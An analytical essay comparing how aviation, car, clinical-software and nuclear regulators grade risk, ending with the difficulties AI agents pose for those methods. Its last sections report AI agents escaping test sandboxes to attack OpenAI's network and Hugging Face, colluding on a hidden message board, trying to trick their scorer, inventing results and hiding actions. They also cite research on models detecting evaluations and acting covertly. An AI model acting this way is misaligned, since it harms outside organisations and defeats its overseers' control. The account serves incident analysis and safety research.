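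Healthesystems defines the first two phases by the number of patients. A patient count measures how much evidence the company has collected, but the state also needs to decide what the evidence must show before doctors stop checking renewals in advance.

### The Reactor Oversight Process

The NRC is the most explicit about varying how closely it oversees each American reactor. Under its Reactor Oversight Process, which began in 2000, every plant gets baseline inspections, and plants with significant problems get more.

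Inspectors first decide whether an observation could affect safety or security. If it could, it becomes an "issue-of-concern", as Morgan Lewis' *NRC Calibrates Performance Deficiency Screening Under the Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) explains. It becomes a *performance deficiency* if the plant failed to meet a requirement or standard and could reasonably have foreseen and prevented the problem. Inspectors set aside minor deficiencies and give the others a colour. For problems with reactor safety equipment, the colour usually depends on how much the deficiency raised the *core damage frequency*, the expected number of core-damaging accidents per year.

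| Colour | Increase in core damage frequency per year |
|---|---|
| Green | Less than 10⁻⁶ |
| White | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| Yellow | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ |
| Red | More than 10⁻⁴ |

Every colour refers to the same feared outcome, so strictly speaking the colours measure risk, not severity alone. The NRC uses other methods to grade findings on areas such as emergency planning and security, which are hard to measure with an accident model.

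Suppose inspectors discover that a wiring mistake would have stopped an emergency generator from starting. The plant's normal core damage frequency is 2 × 10⁻⁵ a year, and it rises to 8 × 10⁻⁵ without the generator. Analysts multiply the difference by the fraction of a year that the fault lasted:

increase = (8 × 10⁻⁵ − 2 × 10⁻⁵) × days ÷ 365

| Days the generator could not start | Increase | Colour |
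|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | Green |
| 37 | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | White |
| 73 | 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yellow |

The same mistake gets a more serious colour rating the longer it goes unnoticed, so plants have a reason to test backup equipment often. If nobody knows when the fault began, analysts generally assume it lasted for half the time since the last successful test.

The company that runs the plant can challenge the preliminary colour, for example by arguing that its crew would have connected a portable generator in time. If the NRC agreed, and this halved the increase, the 73-day fault would fall from yellow to white. The colour can therefore depend on whether the NRC judges that the crew could really have done this.

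The NRC then combines findings with performance indicators, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns, in its *action matrix*. In simplified form:

| Column | Typical results | NRC response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | All green | Baseline inspection |
| 2 | One or two white | An added inspection of the cause and the repair |
| 3 | One yellow, or several white in one area | A broader inspection, including whether the same cause affects other equipment |
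| 4 | One red, or several yellow | An extensive inspection of how the plant manages safety, and possibly formal orders |
| 5 | The NRC no longer trusts the plant to operate safely | Shutdown until the NRC permits a restart |

The 73-day fault would put the plant in column 3. Its owner would have to explain why a mechanic made the mistake and why later tests missed it, and inspectors would look for the same weakness elsewhere. The plant could return to column 1 after the owner convinced inspectors that the cause had been fixed. For 2025, 90 of 95 reactors were in the top category and five were in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

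Changes the NRC adopted in 2025 and March 2026, together with proposed changes to security inspections, reduce baseline inspection hours by 38 per cent (NRC's *Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*). NRC staff called this the most substantial change since the Reactor Oversight Process began. Teams that check whether plants find and correct their own problems will visit every three years and have two fewer members, under the NRC's *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*. Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that three emergency-preparedness inspections will move from every year to every two years. New guidance on screening deficiencies took effect on 18 May 2026. The NRC will also stop leading mock attacks on plants by 2028 and will instead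 observe drills that the plants lead, according to Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026).

The NRC justifies the cuts by pointing to better performance since 2000, new technology, and instructions from Congress and the president. The 2025 results are consistent with better performance, but they come partly from the inspections that the NRC is reducing. If inspectors spend less time at plants, they will probably report fewer problems even if the plants are no safer. The commission has ordered a review of the new engineering inspections after 24 months. For that review to be informative, the reviewers should include problems discovered in other ways, such as through equipment failures, and consider whether the old inspections would have caught them.

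### Evidence from easy conditions

The ETOPS calculation assumes that the remaining engine is as reliable during a diversion as before the other one stopped. In April 2018 the FAA concluded that this assumption was wrong for some Boeing 787s with Rolls-Royce Trent 1000 engines. After one engine stops, the crew normally increases thrust on the other, perhaps for hours. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2018) explains that, at high thrust and certain temperatures and altitudes, the airflow could make some compressor blades vibrate at their resonant frequency until they cracked. Shutting down one engine would therefore make the other more likely to fail.

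Routine flights rarely keep an engine at high thrust for so long, so their good record was weak evidence of how an engine would perform during a long diversion. The FAA acted without first asking for public comments. It cut the limit from 330 minutes to 140, as AIN's *FAA To Lower ETOPS Limits on Some Rolls-powered 787s* (2018) reported, and barred aircraft with some engine versions from ETOPS altogether. An official notice, *CAN 2018 05* (2018), put the affected fleet at about 262 aircraft worldwide. European regulators let engines with new or refurbished blades continue without restriction, but only for their first 300 flights.

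Averages can hide the same problem in cars. Suppose, with invented figures, that a robotaxi has ten incidents per million miles on quiet streets and 100 downtown. A company that drives 95 per cent of its miles on quiet streets will report an average of 14.5 per million. If it then moves the whole fleet downtown, the rate will be nearly seven times higher with the same software. Cruise's first paid driverless service in San Francisco ran only from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m., so it provided little evidence of how the cars would handle afternoon traffic. Regulators need separate results for each set of conditions, based on enough driving in the hardest ones.

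Doctronic's early evidence had a similar gap. In a 2025 company study of urgent-care telehealth cases, its AI's diagnosis matched the clinicians' in four out of five cases and its treatment plan matched in 99 per cent, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2026). These results helped persuade the company and the state to try prescription renewals, but diagnosing a new complaint is a different task from noticing that a patient's long-standing blood pressure drug has started to harm their kidneys. Utah's first phase is useful because it tests the agent on renewals.

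### Unreported incidents

When permission depends on a count of incidents, operators have a reason to count fewer. Many comments on the FAA's proposed ETOPS rule sought to have fewer events counted as engine shutdowns, or to soften the consequences of a high shutdown rate. The FAA's definition of a shutdown also excludes cases where an engine keeps running but doesn't give the thrust the crew wants. The FAA partly makes up for this by requiring airlines to report any loss of control over an engine's thrust, whether or not the engine shuts down.

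A regulator can also be misled about a plant that appears to be doing well. In March 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin stainless-steel lining held back the high-pressure coolant. The NRC had rated the plant in its best category. A few months before the discovery, the NRC had wanted the plant to shut down for an inspection, but it let the plant run until February after the owner argued that this was safe. In 2006 the owner agreed to pay $28 million and accepted that prosecutors could prove its employees had knowingly misled the NRC.

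Davis-Besse later received a red finding, but the colour ratings could not reflect damage that inspectors had not found. The DMV therefore acted sensibly in treating misrepresentation as a separate ground for suspending Cruise, because a company that hides a crash undermines the evidence for all its permits, even if the crash was minor.

### Evidence about an older version

An update to a system can make its good record irrelevant. The FAA deals with this by tying each ETOPS approval to a document that lists the required parts, maintenance and procedures. An airline that changes its equipment or procedures should first consider whether the change undermines the tests behind the approval.

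Software changes more often and less visibly. If Doctronic replaced its underlying model after doctors had reviewed 250 patients, they would have checked only the old model. The new one might be better on average but worse with a particular drug. A state could require the company to run the old cases through every new version and send a doctor any case where the answer changed.

Change control plans require tests for each update, but even a good test becomes less reliable with repeated use. Suppose the maker of the head-scan tool tries 20 retrained versions on the same 500 scans and releases the one with the best score. Part of that score will be luck, because the version happened to suit those scans. The maker can reduce the problem by keeping a second set of scans that it uses only once, on the version it intends to release. It also has to keep adding recent scans, because hospitals replace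 their scanners and a five-year-old test set may no longer resemble current patients' scans.

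## What the four regimes share and where they differ

The four regimes follow much the same steps but differ in who takes each one and who can stop the process. An airline that wants to fly farther from an airport must first satisfy the FAA, and the maker of a head-scan tool must first satisfy the FDA. But an American carmaker with a new lane-centring system can certify its own car and start selling it.

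| | Aviation | Cars | Clinical software | Nuclear power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What engineers rate | A failure condition | A malfunction in a driving situation | An intended use | A plant function |
| Who rates it | The manufacturer, with the regulator's agreement | The carmaker, often with no outside check before sale in the US | The maker, with outside review of most higher-risk products | The designer and owner, with the regulator's agreement |
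| What increases with severity | Required rarity, software checks and backups | Development methods, hardware targets and independence of assessors | Clinical evidence and outside review | Equipment testing, record-keeping and layers of protection |
| Who supervises live | Pilots and controllers | The driver at Levels 1 and 2, a person ready to take over at Level 3, nobody on board at Level 4 | A clinician, or sometimes the patient | Control-room operators |
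| What can lead to withdrawal | An unsafe design or a systemic fault at an airline | A safety defect or, for a Californian permit, unreasonable risk or misleading information | A likelihood of serious harm, or a change outside the approval | Serious inspection findings, or loss of the regulator's trust |

### Does the severity rating come first?

Engineers should assess how severe a failure would be before they decide how much to leave to the machine. If they settle the machine's role first, they may be tempted to understate how severe its failures would be to justify that role.

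Aviation and nuclear power mostly follow this order. Aircraft engineers start rating failures before they have designed the equipment, and nuclear engineers classify a plant's functions before the regulator licenses it. An early rating can still be wrong, as Boeing's rating of MCAS was.

Clinical software only partly follows the order, because the IMDRF category already depends on the software's role. American law departs from it further, since none of its four conditions for exempting software is based on severity.

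The order is weakest for American cars. The carmaker chooses the automation level, the controllability score then depends on that choice, and no regulator has to agree with the result. Tesla switched on Autopilot in October 2015 and recalled its cars over the system's attention checks more than eight years later. European approval of Level 3 cars is closer to the aviation model because an outside authority audits the safety analysis before granting approval.

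Engineers can limit the problem by rating each failure twice, with and without the person's help. The slow drift out of a motorway lane is rated ASIL C if the driver is watching and ASIL D if not. The gap between the two ratings shows how much the carmaker is relying on the driver, and therefore how much evidence it needs that drivers do watch.

### Does higher severity bring more human supervision?

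The four regimes can be compared on severity and live supervision. Severity is the worst harm a single failure could plausibly do, and live supervision is how far safety depends on somebody watching and stepping in.

The systems differ in how much harm a failure could do and how closely people supervise them. A failure of the head-scan tool harms one patient, and a radiologist checks every scan. A Level 2 car could do somewhat more harm, and it gets the closest supervision because the driver has to watch constantly. A driverless taxi could kill just as many people as a Level 2 car, but nobody on board is supervising it. An airliner could do much more harm than either and is only partly supervised. Its pilots monitor the flight and can take over, but they can't check the computers that adjust the engines many times a second. A reactor could do the most harm. Its automatic shutdown gets the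 least human supervision, while the cooling it needs over the following days gets more because staff have time to help.

These points do not form a rising line, but they would rise roughly from left to right if the vertical axis showed prior assurance, from a study of a few hundred scans to a nuclear safety case. Prior assurance also increases with severity inside each regime, as with the software levels in aviation and the device classes in medicine. In aviation and nuclear power, the number of independent layers increases with severity too. Clinical software often has no second layer except the clinician.

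The time available to respond explains the amount of live supervision better than severity does. It explains why supervision differs between a reactor's shutdown and its later cooling, though both are vital. Pilots can act on a collision warning within seconds only because they have rehearsed the response.

Level 2 driving is the exception, since the driver is the main safeguard even against a drift that takes under two seconds. Carmakers chose this arrangement because a driver was already in the car and because supervised software is much easier to build than unsupervised software, but neither reason shows that the driver is a good safeguard.

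### Is the effort proportionate to the danger?

About 39,000 people died on American roads in 2024. American airlines often go a year without a passenger death, though a collision near Washington killed 67 people in January 2025. Nobody has shown that radiation from an American commercial reactor has killed a member of the public. Clinical software has no comparable count, partly because a hospital may never learn that a program contributed to a missed diagnosis.

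The pattern dates back to at least the 1980s. The Manhattan Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, published a comparison for 1982 to 1986 in which Americans were 70 times as likely to die travelling by car as by scheduled airline on the same route. In *Risk Within Reason* (1990), the economists Zeckhauser and Viscusi argued that society was paying too much for too little improvement in health. They also thought regulators focused too much on equipment and too little on human error.

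Yearly deaths are a poor measure of the risk from rare disasters. Suppose, with invented figures, that a type of plant has an accident once in 1,000 years that kills 10,000 people. The average is ten deaths a year, but the chance of seeing no accident in 50 years is about 95 per cent, so 50 years without one is weak evidence of safety. A death toll may also be low because the rules are strict. Even so, ten deaths a year is far fewer than the 39,000 on the roads. To judge whether the effort is proportionate, a regulator would have to compare how much harm the next million dollars would prevent in each field, and on that measure road safety probably deserves more money.

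One defence of the imbalance is that people accept more danger when they choose it. In 1969 the engineer Chauncey Starr used accident records to estimate how much risk Americans accepted for different benefits. He concluded that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so people would accept eight times the risk for twice the benefit.

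These numbers depend on very little data. In *Revealed Preferences*, Otway and Cohen (1975) refitted Starr's figures and found that risk rose with the benefit to the power of 1.8 for voluntary activities and to about the sixth power for involuntary ones. The two lines crossed, so there was no constant ratio of 1,000 between them. The involuntary line had only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had assigned it no benefit. Otway and Cohen still thought personal control affects which risks people accept.

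Starr's other three involuntary risks were motor vehicles, commercial aviation and electric power. Because he classed both driving and flying as involuntary, his ratio can't explain why society tolerates so many more deaths on the road than in the air. Autopilot also imposes an involuntary risk on pedestrians, who have not agreed to a driver's use of it.

Another defence is that one large accident is worse than many small ones that kill the same number of people. Regulators who use steep frequency-consequence curves take this view. Linnerooth-Buyer (1993), in *The Social Mismanagement of Risk?*, distinguishes two reasons for it. If 1,000 people each face a separate one-in-1,000 chance of death, like drivers on different roads, the expected number of deaths is one, the same as if a single event had a one-in-1,000 chance of killing all of them. People might object more to the single event because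 so many could die together, or because nobody in the group can do anything about it.

She finds the concern about control easier to defend. Giving extra weight to deaths that happen together seems to imply that a person's life matters less if they die alone. Ralph Keeney, a decision analyst, had also shown that a policymaker who cares only about the number of deaths can't consistently prefer both a fairer spread of risk and the avoidance of large accidents. If two of the 1,000 people each face a 50 per cent chance of death and the rest face none, the expected number of deaths is still one, but no more than two people can die. Spreading the danger evenly over all 1,000 is fairer but creates a small chance that many will die. Linnerooth-Buyer replies that the contradiction disappears if people also care about how the danger reaches them.

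Passengers can't influence how an airliner flies, which would justify stricter rules for airliners than for ordinary cars. By the same reasoning, a driverless taxi should meet a stricter standard than a car with a human driver, even if both carry the same number of people.

Public opinion does not clearly support the present balance. *What makes risk acceptable?* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) reports a 2013 survey of 75 Americans that repeated a well-known one from 1978. All the participants said how much safer each of 30 activities should be, and about half rated the activities' risks first.

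| | Perceived risk | Killing many at once (1 to 7) | Dread (1 to 7) | How many times safer it should be |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | 64 | 5.97 | 5.28 | 2.5 to 2.7 |
| Motor vehicles | 50 | 4.10 | 2.56 | 4.7 to 7.9 |
| Commercial aviation | 34 | 6.00 | 4.49 | 0.7 to 0.8 |

People dreaded nuclear power more than cars but wanted a larger improvement in cars. They would have accepted slightly more risk in aviation. The sample was small, and people were judging nuclear power with its strict rules already in place, so the answers do not show that they would accept weaker ones. The answers suggest that the imbalance could be corrected by spending more on cars as well as by spending less on reactors.

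A nuclear company also has a commercial reason to spend more on safety than a count of deaths would justify. As Verma and Williams point out, investment in nuclear power has repeatedly fallen after accidents, so a single accident could close the company's market.

### The American dispute over radiation rules

Since 2025 the United States government has argued that some nuclear rules cost more than they are worth. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the *linear no-threshold model*, in which every extra dose of radiation, however small, adds proportionally to the risk of cancer. The order said the model lacked a "sound scientific basis", according to AIP, the American Institute of Physics. He also told the NRC to reconsider ALARA, the principle that companies must keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit.

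In July 2026 the NRC proposed to drop ALARA but keep its main dose limits for workers and the public unchanged. According to the National Law Review's *NRC Proposes Removing ALARA from Radiation Protection Rules* (2026), the agency said ALARA had led to inconsistent practice, subjective enforcement and spending without meaningful safety benefits. The replacement, a "graded approach to dose management", would require companies to add measures such as monitoring and training as expected doses rise towards the limit. Fortune (2026) reported that the Energy Department had already stopped using ALARA.

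The NRC did not accept the criticism of the model itself. Mondaq's *NRC Proposes Overhaul Of Radiation Protection Framework* (2026) reports that the agency concluded the evidence does not currently support a dose below which radiation is categorically safe. In *NRC Proposes to Weaken Radiation Protections, Putting Workers and Communities at Risk*, the Union of Concerned Scientists objected that the agency was weakening protection while confirming the science behind it.

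The two positions are less contradictory than they sound, because a real benefit can still be too expensive. Suppose a plant could spare 100 workers one millisievert each. A common estimate is that one sievert adds about 5 percentage points to a person's risk of fatal cancer, so the saving would prevent

100 × 0.001 × 0.05 = 0.005 deaths

New shielding that costs $1 million would then cost $200 million per death prevented. The Department of Transportation values preventing a death at roughly $14 million, so the money would prevent far more deaths if spent on road safety. But a $20,000 tool that achieved the same reduction would cost only $4 million per death prevented. ALARA, properly applied, would require the tool but not the shielding, while a dose limit alone would require neither. The NRC could have removed much of the ambiguity by giving companies a dollar value per unit of dose, like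 the one it already uses in its own cost-benefit analyses.

Supporters of dropping ALARA expect little difference in practice. Doug True of the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, said companies would keep trying to reduce doses, in KIRO 7's *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety practice*. Work in high-radiation areas is also slow and expensive, which gives companies another reason to avoid it. If True is right, though, dropping ALARA may not save existing plants much money. Edwin Lyman of the Union of Concerned Scientists warned in the same report that parts of the proposal could raise permissible doses in some cases. The American Nuclear Society's *A closer look at NRC’s proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the proposal would raise the dose limits for effluent, the radioactive material that sites release.

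Katy Huff, a nuclear engineer at the University of Illinois, argued in January that weakening radiation rules without new research would not achieve the aim of speeding up nuclear development, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Katy Huff on the impact of loosening radiation regulations* (2026). Comments on the proposal closed on 31 August, and the NRC had not published a final rule by early October.

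ALARA mainly concerns the small doses people receive in normal operation. Backup pumps and inspections guard against a much larger and rarer harm, so even a decisive case against ALARA would not show that reactors have too many of them.

### What all four regimes depend on

However much they spend, regulators in all four fields rely on six conditions:

1. *The function has limits.* Engineers can write down what it does and where it will work, such as on dry motorways or for one type of scan.
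2. *Engineers know how it can fail.* They can't rate a failure that nobody has thought of, and they can't design a safeguard against it except by luck.
3. *It behaves consistently.* Otherwise its past record says little about next year.
4. *The safeguards are independent.* One mistake must not be able to disable both a pump and its backup.
5. *Somebody identifiable operates it, preferably with training.* Pilots and reactor operators train for the system they run, but clinicians and drivers may not.
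6. *An authority can refuse.* The FAA and the NRC can do so before use begins, while NHTSA mostly acts after a car is on sale.

The power to refuse an application also depends on having staff who can find its flaws. Verma and Williams warn that regulators in many sectors have come under the influence of the industries they oversee, where law, money or organisation did not separate the two enough. In 2026 the NRC began letting applicants reuse test data from reactor projects run by the Energy and Defense Departments. Critics feared that this would bypass independent civilian review, though the NRC said it would still evaluate each application itself, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD data*. The NRC is also losing employees faster than usual. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that those leaving were "the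 very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them.

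## Where the assumptions fail for AI systems

Even a regulator with plenty of experienced staff would struggle to apply the older procedures to an AI agent, because an agent may not meet the conditions those procedures depend on. Most of the difficulty comes from *general-purpose models*, which developers train on huge amounts of text and other data and sell for many different tasks. An agent is usually such a model connected to software tools. A small neural network that does one job causes far less difficulty.

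### Limits on what the function does

A brake has one job, so engineers can rate what happens if it fails. A general-purpose model has no single rating, because the possible harm depends on what its user lets it do. Suppose a hospital uses one model in four ways:

| Task | What the model can change | A serious failure |
|---|---|---|
| Answers staff questions about parking | Nothing | Somebody gets a fine |
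| Drafts discharge letters for a doctor to check | A draft | The doctor misses a wrong dose |
| Updates one ward's drug orders | Live prescriptions | A patient dies of an overdose |
| Maintains the hospital's prescribing software | Every patient's prescriptions | Many patients get the wrong drugs |

The model is identical in every row, so the hospital can rate each use but not the model itself.

Rating each permission separately misses the risks that come from combining them. Permission to read patient records and permission to send email may both look fairly safe, but an agent with both can send the records to a stranger. An agent with 20 tools has 20⁵, or 3.2 million, possible sequences of five steps, not counting the different ways to use each tool.

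Operators can also use narrow AI beyond its original limits. CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC describe a vision system that watches for fire in a nuclear plant's auxiliary building. Operators might want to reuse it in a room full of safety equipment, where a missed fire would matter much more. The system might also miss more fires there because it wasn't trained on that room.

It makes sense to rate each deployment, as IMDRF does with a medical product's intended use. This works only if the limits on the model's access hold.

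These assumptions did not hold at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws, in an environment that it had tried to isolate from the internet. If the isolation had worked, a failure would have meant little more than a bad test result. Instead, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents compromised parts of OpenAI's own research network and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The severity depended on what the agents could reach, which was far more than OpenAI had intended.

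Anthropic had the same problem as OpenAI. It disclosed on 30 July that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026).

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* argues that the guardrails on the company's products would have identified the July activity as unsafe. This offers customers some reassurance, but the agents in the test ran with reduced safeguards, so OpenAI had less protection in place for work that turned out to be very risky. Operators at Chernobyl made a similar mistake in 1986, when they disabled some of the reactor's safety systems for a test and the reactor exploded.

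### Knowing how it can fail

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report by the safety consultancy Adelard for Britain's nuclear regulator, argues that AI components often have no clear definition of failure. People tend to use AI for tasks they can't fully specify, because if engineers could state the right output for every input, they could usually write ordinary software instead. Without a full specification, they can't list every output that would count as a failure. The training data in effect becomes the specification, and it may not match what the engineers intended.

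An agent makes this harder because it carries out long plans. Adelard points out that the first steps of a good but unconventional plan can look like a malfunction, so a supervisor might stop an agent that is doing well or fail to stop one that is not. A wrong but plausible answer may show no sign of error, as when the two altitude displays agreed on a wrong height.

Adelard concludes that the safety case has to rest mainly on the system around the AI. A plant's owner could argue that the plant can tolerate any mistake the AI makes, that other equipment or people will catch the mistake, or that the AI prevents more danger than it creates. The owner still needs some evidence that the AI works, but that evidence isn't enough on its own.

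Hospitals rely on doctors without a complete specification of good medicine, but medical schools and licensing boards have long experience of how doctors go wrong. Engineers can define an AI agent's failures by their effects, such as a deleted patient record, even if nobody can describe every correct action. Aviation's hazard assessments work in this way. This supports Adelard's conclusion, because those effects occur in the wider system, but engineers may still miss some of them.

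Some agent failures are already well known. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, documented 44 incidents in which agents acted against their users' intentions. The incidents included escapes from test environments, invented results and attempts by agents to hide what they had done. An escape was therefore foreseeable by July, even if few people would have predicted an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

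### Measuring how often it fails

The 44 incidents show what can go wrong but not how often, because METR did not have a comparable count of the times agents behaved properly. In 2024, CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC said there was no method for calculating the probability that an AI component will fail. Adelard found in 2026 that nobody could yet show that an AI component was as reliable as conventional software is expected to be.

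Testers can't safely generalise from the cases they try on a neural network. Suppose an ordinary program switches off a pump above 80°C. A tester who tries 79, 80 and 81 degrees can be fairly confident about what it will do at 60, because the code treats all the lower temperatures alike. A neural network might be right at 60 and 80 degrees and wrong at 71. Its inputs are also usually images or text, which have far more possible values than a temperature. Many tests need a person to judge the answer, so a company can't run billions of them.

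Attackers make an average failure rate less useful still. Suppose instructions hidden in an email cause an agent to leak data once in every 1,000 attempts. Someone who sends 1,000 such emails has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.63

A worn valve fails at random, but an attacker can keep looking for the input that works best.

AI systems lack a measured failure rate and much of the evidence that regulators accept in its place. For aircraft software, that evidence is careful development. In Britain's nuclear industry, it has two parts: excellent work by the developer and an independent assessment of the finished system. Adelard thinks AI weakens both. Developers haven't settled what good practice is, and following it removes faults less reliably from a trained model than from written code. Independent assessors can do little with most models except test them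 from the outside.

The problem is smaller for narrow tasks where records eventually reveal most mistakes, as in the Swedish mammography trial. An agent that answers emails, books travel and edits contracts has no comparable record of its mistakes.

### Behaving consistently

Even a well-measured failure rate applies only to the version tested. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The update had done well in OpenAI's standard evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days.

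When programmers correct ordinary software, they can often show that the change does not affect the rest of the program, but retraining a model can change its behaviour on any input. Adelard notes that even changing the order of the same training data can produce a significantly different model, so a developer probably has to repeat all the tests after every change. This is also a good reason for EASA's ban on safety-related systems that keep learning in service.

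A company can freeze the version it has tested, which solves much of the problem. But many companies rent a general-purpose model from a developer that will eventually retire it. A frozen model can also become less accurate as sensors age or working conditions change. Most language models generate text partly at random, so an agent may act differently when given the same request twice.

A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. Volkswagen had to program its cars to detect an emissions test, but a language model can detect a test without anyone intending it to. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. For a randomly chosen test and a randomly chosen real case, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the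 test as more test-like 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human comparison group and 50 per cent for guessing.

Recognising a test matters for safety only if it changes what the model does. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), by Bronson Schoen and colleagues, reports evidence that it does. The researchers trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding important information from a user. In one model, the rate of covert actions in tests fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. But the trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, and the researchers showed that this awareness reduced covert actions. Some of the improvement might therefore disappear in real use.

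Both studies used models that are now more than a year old, and newer ones may well be better at spotting tests. Developers can respond by building tests from real tasks and comparing the results with records of actual use. Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that in July, OpenAI's agents tried to trick the automated system scoring them, and that the attack on Hugging Face became part of their research into exploiting that system.

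### Keeping safeguards independent

Suppose ten nuclear plants use AI to look for cracks in pipes, and each system has a 1 per cent chance of being unable to recognise a new kind of crack. If the ten systems fail independently, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.01¹⁰, effectively zero. If they are all copies of one model, the chance is 1 per cent. The average number of plants that miss the crack is the same in both cases, but copies all miss it together. The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC warn about this kind of common-cause failure when several reactor sites use the same AI.

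Older fields also have faults that are shared by every copy of a system. Every 737 MAX had the same MCAS software, but regulators could ground the 737 MAX while other kinds of aircraft kept flying. A few developers supply many of the general-purpose AI models that businesses use, so one fault could affect hospitals, banks and power companies at once. However, one corrected version can replace every copy, provided the correction doesn't introduce a new fault.

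Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Elliot Kim and colleagues compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with the third expected if each had guessed among three wrong answers. The more accurate models made especially similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Adelard suggests that developers could create some variety by training versions on different data, but the effect is unpredictable and each version would need its own tests.

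A second model can still be worth having as a checker. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 2 per cent of tasks, and a checker with independent errors would miss a tenth of those mistakes. That would leave 0.2 per cent. If the checker shares the agent's blind spot in half of the cases and misses a tenth of the rest, 1.1 per cent get through:

2% × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 1.1%

The checker has nearly halved the mistakes, but a safety case that assumed independence would understate the remaining rate more than fivefold.

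Agents can also lose their independence by communicating. In July, OpenAI intended its agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found an unauthorised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to Mint's *AI agents going 'rogue' should prompt the world to think*. About 700 took part in the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that together the agents could pursue goals that none could have achieved alone. An engineer who rated the harm a single agent could do would have underestimated the harm the group could do.

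The incident also weakens the usual case for backups. Engineers can treat a valve jamming and its backup failing as mostly separate events, because a jammed valve doesn't search for a way past the backup. OpenAI's agents, however, found ways around the controls meant to contain them. A safeguard is not independent of an agent that can find or create a gap in it, even if a diagram shows the two as separate.

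### Time for a person to step in

A person who supervises an agent faces the same time limit as a driver or a reactor operator, but has far more to read. Mitchell and colleagues describe how agents produce plans, messages and tool requests faster than people can review them. Users who have to approve step after step develop *approval fatigue* and stop paying close attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and each request takes two minutes to check properly, the user spends six hours and 40 minutes a day on approvals, which is most of the time the agent was meant to save.

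The investigation of the July attack had the same difficulty, even though the attack was over. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI on the investigation, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). At eight hours a day each, they would have had 144 hours in total, or about seven seconds for each of the 70,000 messages and files.

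The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to search the records, although it was one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Mother Jones reports that they found AI unreliable for this work but considered a manual analysis "completely infeasible" in the time they had. They did not notice the model lying, but they were not confident they would have caught it if it had.

The supervisor may also have little training. An agent's supervisor is often its user, who is doing their own work at the same time. Nuclear operators can memorise the logic of their control circuits and notice when one malfunctions, as the three nuclear regulators point out, but nobody can do that with a large neural network.

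A machine can be acceptable even if it acts too fast for human review, as a reactor's automatic shutdown system does. In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) accept full automation for tasks such as balancing an electricity grid within milliseconds, as long as the design and its safeguards keep it safe. A general-purpose agent also acts too fast for human review, but it lacks the evidence that supports a reactor's shutdown system.

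Speed was only one of the problems at OpenAI. The behaviour that led to the attack had emerged more than two months before it, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. A company can act on a warning within weeks, even if a person may be unable to stop an agent within seconds.

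### An authority that can refuse

OpenAI did not need anyone else's permission to run the July tests. American law does not require a licence for a general-purpose model as it does for a nuclear reactor, and no regulator had to agree that the test environment was secure.

OpenAI also set the scope of the outside investigation, asking METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That week included many of the key events, but the behaviour had emerged in May. After an airliner crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself how far back to look. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to lead or closely review investigations of the most serious AI incidents, with access to the training data and the ability to run the models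 involved.

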